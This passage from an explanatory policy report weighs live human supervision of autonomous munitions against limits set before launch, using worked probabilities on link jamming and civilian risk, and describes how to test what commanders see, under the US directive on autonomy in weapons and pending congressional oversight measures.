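| During flight | Mode, permission state, last order, and each target with the evidence for it | Anything that could stop the weapon from keeping its limits, such as a growing position error or a clock fault |
| When reports stop | The weapon should stop attacking | The weapon may attack until its permission expires |
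| After flight | A record of what people saw and ordered | A record showing whether each limit held |

The case for supervision is that people can notice things nobody thought of before launch. The commander may know that the platoon has changed its route, and an operator may recognise a tractor that the software has labelled a tank. For this, the munition has to report each target and then wait. Given the delays assumed earlier for the report, the decision and the order, the wait is at least 20 seconds, which is long enough for a tank to drive behind a building.

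The best objection is that an enemy can make supervision fail by jamming the link. Suppose the link delivers 40 per cent of messages, each independently of the others, and the munition attacks unless somebody vetoes the target. With one announcement and one veto, both arrive only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the commander would appear to be in control but usually could not stop an attack. Repeating the messages helps against scattered losses but much less against long bursts of jamming.

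Designers can reverse the rule so that the munition attacks only with approval. A lost message then prevents an attack instead of allowing one. But a munition that needs a person's approval for every target is semi-autonomous, so this change does not solve the problem of supervising an autonomous one. Supervisors also get tired and trust a reliable machine too much, as the research on displays found, so they may supervise poorly even with a perfect link.

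Limits set in advance work without a communications link, and a commander can think about them calmly before launch. It is also easier to check afterwards whether a weapon kept to its expiry time or boundary than whether an operator was paying attention. Oktenli's proposal to withdraw permissions when the evidence behind them fails is a stricter version of the same idea.

The most serious objection is that the commander learns nothing new after launch, while the situation keeps changing. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters Area B once every 40 minutes on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters during 25 minutes of silence is 46 per cent. Limiting the silence to 10 minutes reduces the chance to 22 per cent, and limiting it to 5 minutes reduces it to 12 per cent, so tighter limits lower the risk but do not remove it.

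The weapon also has to enforce the limits with its own sensors, and a false position can cause it to exceed them. Under this approach, the weapon can report less often, but its reports on its navigation and clock have to be more trustworthy because everything else depends on them.

The directive combines both ideas. Its rule on time and area sets a limit in advance, and its category of operator-supervised weapons depends on a person who can intervene. Munition 4 could also combine them. It could announce targets and accept a veto while the link works. When the link fails, it could fall back to a smaller area and an earlier expiry time. The commander would need to know which arrangement applied at any moment, and after the link failed, the commander could work that out only from rules agreed before launch.

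Supervision, like frequent reporting, makes the most sense near friendly troops and civilians, while preset limits are easier to justify far behind the front or over open sea. The hardest case is a jammed battlefield where civilians still live, because jamming disrupts supervision and the presence of civilians makes preset limits harder to justify.

### Testing what the commander sees

Under the directive, US testers must look for new operating states whenever a weapon's software changes. They then test how the weapon behaves in each new state, as the test office directs. A change to the table of permitted moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

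Suppose an update gives munition 4 a sixth state, "climb", in which it gains height to recover a lost link. With five states there were 20 possible moves from one state to another, and the designers allowed 8 of them. The sixth state adds 10 possible moves. Testers need to confirm that the permitted ones work and that the forbidden ones, such as going straight from "climb" to "engage", never happen.

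They could do all this from the munition's own log without looking at the commander's screen. If the control station has an old list of modes, it may show "climb" as "unknown", keep showing "search", or display the wrong name. The munition would then pass its retest even though the commander couldn't see its actual mode. A test of reporting therefore has to include the control station, the gateway and the map.

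The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The directive adds that tests must be realistic and include opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. For status reports, that means testing with a bad link. A useful trial could go like this:

1. Range radar and cameras record what the munition really does, independently of its own sensors.
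2. Testers degrade the link in several ways: scattered losses, one-minute bursts, and delays that leave the connection open.
3. Without warning the crew, they introduce events such as a refused recall, a frozen display or a false satellite position.
4. At random moments they ask the commander where the munition is, what mode it is in and whether it may attack, and compare the answers with the record.

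A contract that specifies only the loss rate would let a supplier choose the easier test, in which losses are scattered. Losses that come in bursts make the commander's information much older, even at the same rate.

The trial should also measure how often the commander learns within, say, 15 seconds that a munition has not obeyed a recall, because the percentage of reports the station receives shows only how well the link works. Suppose the requirement is that commanders miss this deadline in fewer than one recall in 20. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers need 59 recalls in a row without a miss, since 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 5 per cent. For fewer than one in 100, they need 299. Recalls during the same jamming are not independent trials, so 59 recalls on three flights would give much weaker evidence than 59 recalls on separate flights.

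Few programmes can afford that many flights for every software update. The directive encourages simulation and other automated tools, which can run thousands of recalls overnight. But a simulation includes only the failures its designers thought of. The best use of a few real flights is probably to check whether the simulated link fails the same way as the real one.

Weapons laid out on the ground need a different measure, because a platoon that has to cross the whole field needs the display to be right about every weapon at once. Suppose a unit has 60 networked munitions in a field, and the display shows the correct state of each one 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The display is then right about all 60 at once only 30 per cent of the time, which an average score per munition would not show.

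In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines cover more than the rule on status feedback, so the finding raises a general concern about compliance but does not show that any particular display failed.

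Pressure to move quickly is also growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes rapid building and adaptation. The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's AI quickly. Frequent updates help a weapon keep up with new jamming, but each one can change what the weapon reports, and old control stations may not process the changed reports correctly.

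Congress is considering more outside scrutiny of autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved rules on them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS describes provisions in the Senate's defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notice of waivers a requirement under federal law. Incident reports would be most useful if they included a copy of what was on the operator's and commander's screens. Outsiders still lack this for the drone boats off California.
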